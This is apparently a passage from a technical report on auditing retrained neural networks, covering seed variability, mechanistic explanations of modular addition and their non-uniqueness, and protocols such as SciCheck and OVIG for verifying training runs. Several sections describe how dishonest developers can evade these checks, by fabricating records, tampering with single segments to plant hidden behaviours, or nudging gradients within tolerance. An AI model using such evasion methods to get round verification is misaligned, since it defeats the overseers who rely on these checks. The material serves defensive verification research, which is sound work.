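The results for rewarded skills are more reassuring. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models with 32 billion weights to write programs, using three seeds for each training method. The share of problems solved had a standard deviation across seeds of about half a percentage point or less. As in the puzzle experiment, though, the stable result was the one that training rewarded.

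Anyone measuring such differences must also separate them from randomness in a single model's answers. A sampling seed fixes the random choice of tokens without changing the weights. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that changing only this seed, at an ordinary level of randomness, switched models between refusing and complying on 12–24% of prompts. A tester who asks two retrained models each question only once could mistake this variation for an effect of retraining.

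Many safety measurements still come from one training run per model and method. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) benchmarks 104 combinations, and running additional seeds for all of them would have required much more computing. Its uncertainty estimates therefore cover the choice of test questions but not the full variation between training runs.

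## Whether retrained networks use the same internal algorithm

Explaining a network takes much more work than testing it, so an auditor would like to reuse an explanation after the developer retrains the network. The old explanation may not fit the retrained network, even if its answers are similar, because two networks can reach the same answers by different steps.

Universality is the hypothesis that networks trained on similar data develop similar internal mechanisms. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four ways networks can be alike: they can give the same outputs, follow the same steps, represent the same information, or contain individual units that do the same job.

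### Adding on a clock

Much of the debate about universality concerns modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 9 = 4, because the count starts again after 12. Researchers usually train networks on larger versions, for example with 59 numbers. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, and nothing in the input shows that 8 comes after 7.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how small transformers solve this task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the method the Clock algorithm and describe three steps:

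1. Place each number on a circle. On a clock of 12, each number takes up 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 9 at 270.
2. Add the angles. The sum is 480 degrees, which is the same direction as 120 degrees.
3. Choose the number at that angle, which is 4.

The network stores positions on the circle as coordinates, so it can't add angles directly. If the two numbers are at angles A and B, the coordinates of their sum are

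cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B

The number 7 has the coordinates (−0.87, −0.5) and 9 has (0, −1). The formulas give (−0.5, 0.87), the position of 4. To use the formulas, the network must multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention makes possible.

The network then gives each candidate answer, at angle C, the score cos(A + B − C). The right answer, 4, scores 1, but 3 and 5 score 0.87, so a little noise could change the result. Using several circles makes the answer more reliable. Suppose a second circle places each number 150 degrees after the previous one. The total score for 4 is then 2, and no other number scores more than 1. Each circle has a frequency, which is the number of full turns made while counting through the whole clock. The first circle has a frequency of one and the second has a frequency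 of five. Nanda's group found three to eight frequencies in its networks, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025).

### A second method for the same sums

Zhong and colleagues trained similar transformers in which attention was constant and could not multiply the two numbers. These networks also placed numbers on circles, but then took the average of the two points. On a 12-hour clock, 7 and 9 add up to 4, and their average lies in the direction of 8. The numbers 1 and 3 also add up to 4, and their average lies in the opposite direction, towards 2. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its average on this line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The lines divide the circle into slices, so they named this the Pizza algorithm.

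Finding the right line requires only absolute values, which ReLU units can compute, as in relu(x) + relu(−x). The score for a candidate answer is

|cos((A − B)/2)| · cos(A + B − C)

The first factor is the average's distance from the centre. It is 0.87 for 7 and 9, but zero for 1 and 7, which lie opposite each other. The pairs 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different sums, but both averages fall on the centre, so the network can't distinguish them using this circle alone. Further circles help on a clock with 59 numbers, because two numbers that are almost opposite on one circle can be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a Pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

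The extra factor also lets researchers identify the algorithm from a network's outputs. In a Pizza network, the score for the right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are, but in a Clock network it should not. Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in one network and found that the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

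Networks with strong attention tended to learn the Clock algorithm, while those with weak attention tended to learn Pizza. Widening the network also made Pizza more likely. A developer who slightly changes the design before retraining could therefore change the algorithm, even though both versions get every sum right.

Many networks fitted neither description. Among the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy on held-out sums, only 34% had circular embeddings, in which the stored positions of the numbers form circles. With two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes circles as a robust regularity across studies of this task. Part of the disagreement may arise because Zhong and colleagues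 counted only nearly perfect circles and deliberately varied the networks' design.

### One scheme for both methods

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and Pizza algorithms are two versions of a single scheme, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 7 + 9 = 16 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 0 when divided by 4. Among the numbers from 0 to 11, only 4 has both remainders, so they are enough to find the sum modulo 12.

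A clock of 59 can't be split this way, because 59 is a prime number. According to McCracken and colleagues, networks instead use groups of numbers that are close together on a circle. For the clock of 12, the neighbours of 4 are 3 and 5 on the first circle, and 9 and 11 on the second. If one unit is active for the answers 3, 4 and 5, and another for 9, 4 and 11, only 4 activates both.

To test this account, McCracken and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers on clocks of many sizes. When they replaced the units' responses with fitted waves, the networks still got every sum right under a wide range of training settings. Transformers needed more complicated waves after the first layer. On a clock of 66, which has exact divisors, the networks used the frequencies that correspond to those divisors more often than others, as we would expect if they were approximating the theorem.

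The scheme doesn't determine which frequencies a network uses, and their number can change with the network's design. Usually a handful is enough, and the number grows only with the logarithm of the clock's size. But networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learn every possible frequency, about half as many as there are numbers on the clock. McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding a layer or trainable embeddings changes this.

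In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the disputed networks, a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong's group had published. In both, the numbers entering the first layer of ReLU units formed the flat disc that results from adding two points on a circle, which is the Pizza pattern. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave nearly the same result for both designs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

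Another design, which receives the two numbers side by side, produced a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A torus preserves both angles, and adding the coordinates flattens it into the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues therefore place all these networks in one family.

This is good evidence that the networks have a lot in common, but it doesn't remove the difference Zhong and colleagues measured in the outputs. With only one circle left, their Pizza network failed for particular distances between the two numbers, while their Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance. Someone who wants to predict a network's mistakes needs this detail, which the general scheme omits. The scheme also lacks independent confirmation, because all five people who wrote the first paper also worked on the second.

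### What recurs in language models

Nobody knows the full algorithm of a language model, so researchers look for parts that recur across models. Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2-style models that differed only in their random seeds, looking for neurons that were active on the same inputs. Over 100 million tokens, they calculated the correlation between each neuron in one model and every neuron in the others. A correlation of 1 means that two neurons always rise and fall together. The researchers then subtracted the correlation that random mixtures of neurons would reach, and called a neuron universal if the average excess was above 0.5.

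In the medium-sized model, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) counted as universal, compared with 4.2% in a smaller version. Most universal neurons had a clear meaning. For example, one was active when the previous token contained a comma, and another was active in medical texts.

These percentages depend on the threshold, which Gurnee and colleagues admit has no principled basis. Models with a low share could still represent the same information, because few individual neurons will match if the models store the same features in different combinations of neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that universal neurons appear early in training and mostly stay universal, and that switching off all the non-universal neurons hardly changed the predictions. The second result would be very surprising if universal neurons were as rare as in Gurnee and colleagues' models, so it needs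 an independent check.

The similarity is easier to see at a larger scale. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with three million weights and 16 attention heads four times, each from a different seed. For each head and each token in a text, they estimated whether small changes to the head's weights that harm the model overall also tend to harm the prediction of that token. If they do, the head probably supports the prediction. This gives 16 numbers per token, which they condensed into a two-dimensional map.

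The map of the main model is a long, thin shape with separate regions for different kinds of token, such as numerals, word beginnings and word endings. Spaces form a "fin" that emerges during training. Wang and colleagues report that the overall shape and its development were remarkably similar across the four seeds, with some differences.

This judgement rests largely on comparing pictures of very small models. The similarity may also come partly from the text, since every model must distinguish the end of a word from a space. So the map suggests retrained models divide the task in a similar way, but it doesn't show the steps any of them follows.

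### Many explanations of one network

Comparing explanations of two networks assumes that each network has one correct explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively.

Their main example computes "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A program can do this in several ways. It can check that at least one input is 1 but not both, or it can check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". A made-up network shows how both descriptions can fit:

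0.5·[relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁)] + 0.5·[relu(x₁ + x₂) − 2·relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)]

The first bracket checks the two cases separately, and the second subtracts the "both" case from the sum. For inputs 1 and 0, each half contributes 0.5, and the output is 1. If any output above 0.25 counts as "yes", we can delete either half, and the other still gives the right answer for all four inputs. One researcher could report the first algorithm and another the second, each with perfect test results.

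Méloux and colleagues' trained network had two hidden layers of three units each. They searched it in two directions:

- Starting with the network, they tried the possible subnetworks and found 85 that computed the function perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each unit as a logical operation such as "and" or "or". On average, each subnetwork allowed about 536 consistent readings.
- Starting with the algorithm, they took two candidate programs and looked for units that could hold the programs' intermediate results. To test a match, they replaced the values in those units and checked whether the output changed as the program predicted. Both programs passed perfectly, with 159 possible placements between them.

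As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, probably because it left less of the network unused.

These totals overstate how many different algorithms fit, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even when both describe the same algorithm but place it in different units. They acknowledge that networks this small may be a special case, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 subnetworks that worked.

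Multiple explanations are not always a problem. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently and make the same predictions. If an explanation correctly predicts what a network will do and shows how to change it, an engineer may not need it to be the only one. But an auditor has to worry if the explanations make different predictions about untested inputs, or if one of them omits a part of the network that could cause harm.

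### Features that depend on the tool's seed

The same problem affects the features that sparse autoencoders find in a model's activations. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several autoencoders on the same language model, with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed for the autoencoders' initial weights. Any difference in the features therefore came from the autoencoders rather than the language model.

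The researchers used the Hungarian algorithm to pair up the features of two autoencoders, then measured each pair's cosine similarity, which is 1 if two patterns point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if its reading and writing patterns were both matched to the same feature in the other autoencoder, each with a similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 45 degrees). Only 30% of the features were shared for Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion weights, compared with 42% for the much smaller Pythia-160M.

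Even with nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Some of these features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. An auditor who relies on one autoencoder will therefore miss some meaningful features. The rarest features were the least likely to recur, which is a particular problem for an auditor looking for behaviour that only a rare input triggers.

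An older type of autoencoder was more stable across seeds than the newer type that Paulo and Belrose mainly tested, and earlier studies of smaller autoencoders had found that more than 90% of features were shared. Longer training increased the overlap, while adding features reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

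### Whether stricter tests narrow the choice

One reply is that so many explanations pass because the tests are too weak. In the made-up network for "exclusive or", deleting half of the units lowers the output from 1 to 0.5 without changing the yes-or-no answer. Both short explanations therefore pass a test that checks only that answer, but they fail one that requires the output to stay at 1, because neither half produces that output alone.

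Méloux and colleagues say that choosing the simplest explanation is not enough, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They suggest that an explanation could instead be required to account for every part of the network, including why the parts it omits don't matter.

Parameter decomposition already has a similar requirement, because the unimportant parts must be removable in any combination. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that parts which meet all their requirements are strong candidates for the network's true mechanisms, assuming such mechanisms exist. If they are right, repeating the decomposition with a new seed should produce the same parts.

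The evidence so far is mixed. Vigouroux and Sharkey compared full decompositions of the four-layer language model with different seeds. On average, the cosine similarity between a part and its best match in the other decomposition was 0.51 for the reading patterns and 0.48 for the writing patterns. An average near 0.5 could mean that half of the parts recur exactly and the rest don't, or that most recur only roughly. These averages can't be compared directly with the 30% and 42% for autoencoders, which are shares of features above a threshold.

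The agreement was much stronger when Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed only what the same model does with "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". Two seeds gave very similar reading patterns, although some writing patterns in the attention layers matched less well. They also decomposed each phrase separately and compared the results with the joint decomposition. Of its 77 parts, 69 had a strong match:

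- 18 only in the decomposition for numpy;
- 19 only in the one for pandas;
- 32 in both.

Stricter tests seem to narrow the possible explanations for two short, memorised phrases, but they have not yet produced a unique explanation of a whole language model. Vigouroux and Sharkey also warn that networks sometimes perform one task with several redundant mechanisms. A decomposition might keep only some of them, because those are enough to reproduce the behaviour.

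### What an auditor can reuse after retraining

An explanation of the original network is most useful as a hypothesis about the retrained one, because testing a specific hypothesis is usually easier than starting again. How much of the explanation still holds depends on how detailed it is.

| Finding about the old network | Use after retraining | What to check in the new network |
|---|---|---|
| General method, such as combining several circles | hypothesis | whether the method reproduces the new network's outputs |
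| Frequencies, units and weights involved | none without a new match | where the new network carries out each step |
| Labelled feature | something to look for | whether it exists and affects the output |
| Predicted mistake | test case | whether the new network makes it |
| No harmful mechanism found | none | the whole search again |

For modular addition, an auditor can check every possible input. The auditor can find the new network's frequencies, replace its units with the corresponding waves, and compare the answers on all 3,481 pairs of numbers modulo 59. If they all match, the new network uses the same general method, even if every frequency has changed.

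The auditor can test a language model on only a sample of inputs, but predicted mistakes can still be useful. For example, Gao and colleagues' prediction that long lists cause bracket mistakes held for ordinary models as well as a sparse one, although the ordinary models might make the same mistakes for a different reason.

Before attributing a difference between two models to retraining, auditors need to know how much their tool's results vary on a single model. Suppose an autoencoder trained on the old model and one trained on the new model share 30% of their features. If two autoencoders trained on the old model with different random seeds also share only 30%, the comparison gives no evidence that retraining changed anything. Auditors should therefore repeat the analysis of each model with several seeds and use the disagreement within each model as the baseline.

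Using the same random seed for the analysis tool on both models can make the results easier to compare, but it can also hide how much the explanation depends on the tool. Paulo and Belrose mention a study that matched features between neighbouring layers of a model, using a published collection of autoencoders all trained from the same seed. They think the good matches probably depended on the shared seed.

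## Checking that a training run was carried out as stated

An auditor who can't fully explain a network can still check how the developer produced it. They use evidence from the training run to test whether the declared procedure, applied to the declared data, produced the published weights.

A verifier can check short stretches of a training run by repeating them. If the verifier starts from the same saved state and uses the same batches in the same order, the result after a few dozen steps should match the original up to rounding. Repeating the whole run and comparing the final weights is usually inconclusive, because runs carried out as stated still end at different weights. Rounding alone is enough to cause this unless the developer made every operation deterministic. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, point out that there is therefore no single correct result to compare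 with.

### Replaying a few segments

A check built on this idea has four steps:

1. During training, the developer saves the network's state at regular intervals and records the batches used in between. The state includes the weights and anything else that training needs in order to continue.
2. The developer publishes a hash of these records and so can't replace them unnoticed.
3. A random draw picks some of the segments between saved states.
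4. The verifier loads the state at the start of each drawn segment, repeats the steps on the same batches, and compares the result with the state recorded at the end.

The draw of segments has to come after the developer publishes the hash, because a developer who knew the segments in advance could train only those and invent the rest.

A replay rarely lands on exactly the recorded weights, so the verifier needs a tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues compare it with

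relative error = distance from replayed end to recorded end / distance from replayed end to start

The one-weight network from the section on retraining shows what this measures. Each training step moves its weight w halfway towards the current example's answer. If a segment starts at w = 0 and uses an example with answer 1, then one with answer 0, the replay moves w to 0.5 and then to 0.25.

| Recorded end | What the developer did | Relative error |
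|---|---|---|
| 0.2500001 | trained honestly on hardware that rounds differently | 0.0000004 |
| 0.2 | changed the first answer from 1 to 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0 | skipped the segment | 1 |

A tolerance of 0.01 would accept the first record and reject the other two.

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced this kind of check to settle disputes over stolen models and to detect computers that return faulty or falsified results in shared training jobs. The developer trains as usual and keeps a log. A thief who has the final weights but no log would need to invent a path to them from random initial weights. Jia and colleagues argue that working backwards along such a path takes at least as much computing as training. Nguyen and colleagues report that later researchers constructed logs that pass the check with less computing than honest training.

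### A set of honest runs

Nguyen and colleagues published SciCheck in November 2026 for scientists who verify each other's work. Its specification fixes only part of a task, such as the data and what the finished network must achieve. The developer can experiment freely within these limits. Then, before starting one run, the developer posts a blueprint that fixes all its remaining details.

Many different training records can result from following the same specification. SciCheck therefore treats a run as correct if its record belongs to the set H of records that an honest developer would produce. A good check has two properties:

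- **Completeness.** If a record T is in H, then Pr[accept T] ≥ 1 − false rejection rate.
- **Soundness.** If a cheating developer submits a record T that violates the specification, then Pr[accept T] ≤ false acceptance rate.

The two rates pull against each other, since a stricter tolerance catches more cheating but also rejects more honest work.

SciCheck examines each run in two ways. First, the verifier trains a reference network under the same blueprint and records about 15 statistics at every step, such as the size of the gradient. The verifier then uses a statistical model to test whether the developer's statistics resemble those of the reference run. Second, the verifier replays ten randomly chosen segments of the developer's run, each 50 steps long.

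Nguyen and colleagues tested SciCheck on 1,620 training runs, a quarter of them honest. They used three kinds of network with about 100,000 to 500,000 weights: a plain network for particle-physics data, a convolutional network that tells cats from dogs, and an autoencoder that compresses and rebuilds handwritten digits. The dishonest runs cheated in one of three ways:

- reversing the sign of randomly chosen gradient entries;
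- corrupting some of the training examples, mostly by changing their labels;
- stopping early and fabricating the rest of the record from earlier, genuine statistics.

Each kind of cheating affected 10%, 30% or 50% of the entries, examples or steps. The main score was F1, which combines precision P, the share of rejected runs that really were dishonest, with recall R, the share of dishonest runs that the check rejected:

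F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect check scores 1, and rejecting every run would have scored 0.40.

| Network | F1 | Honest runs rejected | Runs accepted with a tenth of the steps fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.966 | 0% | 38% |
| Convolutional | 0.906 | 4.4% | 47% |
| Autoencoder | 0.976 | 0% | 31% |

The F1 scores are high largely because of the attacks chosen. Reversed gradients and corrupted examples affect every step, so replaying any segment exposes them, and SciCheck rejected all of these runs. Fabrication leaves part of the run untouched, and SciCheck often missed it when that part was large.

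The replays alone matched the full check for the plain network and the autoencoder, and slightly beat it for the convolutional network, where the statistics led to additional false rejections.

The most useful statistic measures how much of the gradient points in a consistent direction. If ḡ is the average of the gradient's entries and σ their standard deviation, it is

η = ḡ² / (ḡ² + σ²)

Reversing the sign of a share s of the entries leaves their sizes unchanged but shrinks the average to about (1 − 2s)ḡ, so η falls to about (1 − 2s)² of its value in an honest run. With 30% of the signs reversed, 16% of η remains, below SciCheck's threshold of 40% of the verifier's own value. With 10% reversed, 64% remains and most runs pass this test.

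Statistics can't expose a fabricated record whose entries come from genuine training. The statistical detectors ranked a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. The developer also supplies the statistics and could submit ones from a different, honest run.

Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as one retraining, mostly because the verifier trains a full reference network. Replaying the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. A verifier who relied on replays alone could presumably save most of the time, but would still need some honest training to set the tolerance.

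### How many segments to draw

Suppose the developer never computed a share s of the segments. Each draw lands on a computed segment with probability at most 1 − s, and the run passes only if all k draws do. Therefore

Pr[pass] ≤ (1 − s)ᵏ

With a tenth missing and ten draws, the limit is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, which roughly agrees with the measured rates of 31% to 47%. The verifier needs at least 29 draws to catch at least 95% of such runs, because 29 is the smallest k for which 0.9ᵏ ≤ 0.05.

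Checking 29 segments is enough whether the run had a hundred segments or a million. The number needed rises sharply as the fabricated share shrinks. If the developer fabricated only 1% of the run, the same confidence requires 299 draws.

The formula gives little protection against a developer who tampers with only one segment, for instance to plant a hidden behaviour. The verifier notices only if the draw includes that segment. With ten draws, the chance of this was 1.5% to 12%, depending on the length of the run. The convolutional network's run had 83 segments, and the verifier would have to replay 79 of them to have a 95% chance of catching one altered segment.

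### When the tolerance is wrong

The formula also assumes that every fabricated segment fails its replay, but whether a segment fails depends on the tolerance. SciCheck's verifiers replayed segments of their own reference run and set the tolerance at ten times the largest error they saw, with a small minimum. For the convolutional network, whose GPU calculations do not repeat exactly, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84.

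With a tolerance of 0.84, a replay can miss the recorded end by 84% of the distance the weights travelled and still pass. In the one-weight example, the developer who changed an answer would fail with a tolerance of 0.05 but pass easily with 0.84. In the experiment, one draw landed on the segment in which a cheating developer had stopped training after 35 of 50 steps, and the run passed because the relative error was 0.58 and the tolerance was 0.65. Yet about 3% of honest runs of the convolutional network failed the replay check, so some verifiers' tolerances were too strict.

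The statistical judge has a similar weakness because it relies on a single reference run. Nguyen and colleagues set its thresholds to reject fewer than 5% of honest runs, then tested it with new verifiers. These rejected an average of 5.2% to 9.6% of honest runs, depending on the kind of network. Most of the false rejections came from one verifier per kind of network, whose reference run was atypical. Several reference runs would probably better show how much honest runs vary, but each requires training the network again in full.

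The protocol itself has two gaps. First, SciCheck does not require each recorded segment to start where the previous one ended, so a developer could submit segments from one run and the final weights of another. Comparing the hash of each segment's end with that of the next segment's start, and the hash of the last segment's end with that of the submitted network, would close this gap. Second, SciCheck reveals its draws gradually during training, so once all ten have appeared, the developer knows that nobody will check the remaining segments. Deciding independently for each segment whether to check it would prevent this, because the developer could then learn nothing about later draws from earlier ones.

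Nguyen and colleagues did not test forgeries designed to pass a replay, and their networks were thousands of times smaller than a typical language model. The measured error rates therefore apply only to simple cheating on small networks.

### Comparing gradients instead of weights

Part of the difficulty is that a distance reduces millions of differences to one number. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes that different saved states can therefore lie within the same tolerance.

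*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing gradients instead. The method is designed for companies that pay an outside provider to fine-tune a model. A committee replays a drawn segment from its recorded start. It then computes gradients at the replayed and recorded ends, using the same batch, and compares them entry by entry.

To find out how much honest runs can differ, Su and colleagues repeated training segments on ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. They took the largest difference for each entry, calculated percentiles across all the entries, and multiplied these percentiles by three to set the boundary. A replay passes only if its differences stay within the boundary at every percentile, both in absolute terms and relative to the size of the gradient.

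Suppose a gradient has a million entries and rounding changes each by 0.001. The overall distance is √(1,000,000 × 0.001²) = 1. If a provider also changes one entry by 0.5, the distance rises only to about 1.12. A limit of 3 on the distance would accept this, but the largest difference is now 500 times what rounding alone produces, so a percentile test would reject it.

Su and colleagues first tried four shortcuts, such as leaving out a tenth of each batch or calculating at lower precision than declared. OVIG detected all of them in every segment examined. In a harder test, the provider knew the boundary and added to the gradient a small push towards chosen wrong answers, as strong as it could be without failing the check. The targets were inputs on which the model's top two answers were nearly tied. Without any check, the attack succeeded on 86% of the targets for Qwen3-4B, a language model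 with about four billion weights.

The table shows how often it succeeded when the provider had to pass a check. The weight-distance check is Su and colleagues' own version of Proof-of-Learning.

| Steps per segment | Weight distance | OVIG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 5% | 0% |
| 100 | 13% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 0% |

Longer segments require a looser weight tolerance, which lets an attacker's weights differ more and still pass. For a ResNet, 60% of the attacks passed the weight-distance check even with segments of one step. These results favour checking gradients, although another group might have tuned the weight-distance check better.

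Testing the finished model isn't enough to detect such tampering. In a related experiment, an unconstrained attack changed all ten chosen answers of a ResNet but lowered its overall accuracy only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

Before Su and colleagues tripled the boundary, OVIG wrongly rejected at most 0.433% of honest steps. When they reused a tripled boundary on different data, it wrongly rejected up to 1.1% of honest segments. A single failed segment is enough to reject a run, so if each of 25 segments had an independent 1.1% chance of failing, about 24% of honest runs would be rejected. The boundary therefore needs to fit the training job being checked.

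Su and colleagues estimated the cost for a run of a million steps that trains about 25 million of Qwen3-4B's weights. Saving a state every 2,000 steps divides the run into 500 segments. If five committee members each replayed 25 segments, this would add 14.3% to the cost of training. The saved states would take up about 46 gigabytes, compared with about 90 terabytes if the provider saved every step.

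Drawing 25 of 500 segments still gives only a 5% chance of finding a single altered one. OVIG tries to make cheating unprofitable by requiring the provider to pay a deposit, which it loses if a replay fails. The deposit L must satisfy

L > [saved cost + (1 − p) × hidden gain] / (p − f) − payment

where p is the chance of detection and f the chance of rejecting an honest run. With p = 5% and f = 0.5%, every additional dollar of hidden gain raises the required deposit by about $21. This can deter a provider who wants to save computing time, but it is hard to set a deposit for a saboteur whose gain nobody can estimate.

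OVIG also assumes that most committee members are honest, and it requires committee members to have access to the training data. It does not cover attacks on the optimizer's stored state, the extra numbers that some training procedures carry from step to step.

### Proving every step

A cryptographic proof can cover a whole training run instead of a sample of it. The developer computes the proof, and anyone can check it within seconds. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the verifier learns nothing about the private data or weights except that the claim is true. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that the final weights were produced by running a declared training program on a public initial model, using a dataset that the developer has committed to.

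Most such proofs write the calculation as equations between whole numbers modulo a large prime, and then express claims about these equations as polynomials. A test at a random point exposes a false claim because two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points. Two different straight lines, for example, cross at most once, so if we calculate modulo 101, a false line matches the true one at no more than one of the 101 possible points. *VeriLoRA* (2025) uses a prime of about 254 binary digits, so a false claim has practically no chance of passing. For functions that don't translate easily into such equations, the developer proves that every input-output pair appears in a table of correct pairs.

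Producing the proof is the expensive part. Researchers report the following times for a single training step, on different hardware:

- less than a second for a network with ten million weights, using a system called zkDL, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025);
- about 15 minutes for the image classifier VGG-11, using a system called Kaizen, according to Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*;
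- 122 to 249 seconds for fine-tuning language models with 3 to 13 billion weights, in *VeriLoRA*.

For the language models, training updated only small adapters and used one example per step. Even so, proving 1,000 steps at 122 seconds each would take about 34 hours. In the experiment, preparing cryptographic commitments took a further 156 to 554 seconds, and checking the proof took less than four seconds.

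According to Xia, Xu and Wang's *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), proving such a fine-tuning step takes about 1,000 times as much work as the step itself, partly because the proof must account for every intermediate value. For a model with seven billion weights, this took about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, but the system handled one layer at a time and so fitted on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that full training is harder to prove because it is a long sequence of steps, each of which depends on the last and often on random choices.

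Trusted hardware, which records what a processor ran, is much faster than a cryptographic proof, but users have to trust its maker. Another option is to have several providers repeat the same deterministic computation and settle any dispute. According to Xia and colleagues, this works if at least one provider is honest.

Cryptographic proofs don't avoid the problem of rounding either. Das, Gupta and colleagues explain in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) that most existing systems replace the original numbers with scaled and rounded ones, then prove that the calculation on those numbers was done exactly. The proof doesn't directly show how close the result is to the unrounded answer. So if a developer trained a network with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the result of the rounded calculation could differ from the published weights even when the proof is valid.

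Das and colleagues developed a proof system in which both sides calculate approximately. It uses two tolerances, Δ₀ and a larger one, Δ. For a claimed output y and an exact output C(x), the verifier should

- accept an honest proof if |y − C(x)| ≤ Δ₀;
- reject with high probability if |y − C(x)| > Δ.

Between these limits, the verifier may do either. Allowing a small error at each stage gives a dishonest developer many chances to cheat a little. The verifier checks the stages from the output back to the input. Das and colleagues set the tolerances in the opposite order, starting with the final check on the input, so that a large error in the output can't shrink unnoticed along the way. Their result is theoretical, and they do not report testing it on a training run.

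### What a passed check establishes

A passed replay is evidence that the developer followed the declared procedure, though a deviation could be within the tolerance or missed by the sample. A cryptographic proof can instead give near certainty about the calculation it covers. But following the procedure doesn't make the resulting model acceptable.

The declared data may themselves be faulty, and repeating the training would not reveal this. SciCheck detected corrupted labels because the verifier repeated the training with the correct ones. If the blueprint had named the corrupted dataset, every replay would have matched.

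Even with good data, a correct procedure can produce very different results. For example, Feng and colleagues' 20 copies of a small language model admitted their failures at very different rates. If every run followed the declared procedure, all 20 should pass a replay.

A developer can still pick the best of many honest runs. SciCheck's ledger keeps every blueprint a developer posts, including those of rejected runs, but has no record of what the developer tried before posting.

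A model may still be good if its training run fails the check. A developer who used a different learning rate from the one declared has made a false statement about the run, but may have trained a better network.

Liang and colleagues say that proving a full training run takes too much computation to be practical for transformers, so they instead prove how a model performs on a test. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer can't tune the model to them. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and this time does not depend on how long the model was trained. Such a proof does not show how the weights were produced, but it covers the model's behaviour, which a replay of training does not assess.

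## Whether to accept one fixed model or a range

An inspector can approve one fixed model, any model within a stated range, or a combination of the two. A test result, even one with a cryptographic proof, does not determine how good a model has to be or whether approval should also cover its retrained versions.

Suppose a hospital uses a network to detect skin cancer in photographs. The hospital has bought new cameras, so the developer wants to retrain the network.

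If the hospital approves one fixed model, it records the hash of the network it tested and runs only that file. The retrained network has a different hash and needs a full new check. The hospital therefore always uses exactly what it tested, and nobody has to judge whether a change is harmless. But the hospital must do a new check even for a network that computes the same function with its units in a different order. A matching hash also doesn't show that the network is good. Until the new check is complete, the hospital has to keep using the old network, which may do badly with the new cameras.

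If the hospital approves a range, it lists the properties an acceptable network must have, such as a maximum share of missed cancers. The developer can install any retrained network that has them. This policy concerns quality directly, but the list covers only what somebody thought to measure. Without a record of the exact file, somebody could also swap the network after the test.

The hospital can combine the two policies by approving a list of properties and a training procedure in advance. It then tests each retrained network against the list. If the network passes, the hospital records its hash and runs only the file with that hash, without needing a new approval.

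### Defining the range

An acceptance range is a set A of models f that meet stated bounds:

A = {f : E(f) ≤ a, E_g(f) ≤ b for every group g, R(f) ≤ c, B(f) ≤ d}

- E(f) is the share of cases from the intended use that the model gets wrong.
- E_g(f) is the same share within group g, so b limits the error for the worst-served group.
- R(f) is the share of cases in which a small disturbance, such as a slight blur, changes the answer.
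- B(f) is the share of cases in which the model does something prohibited.

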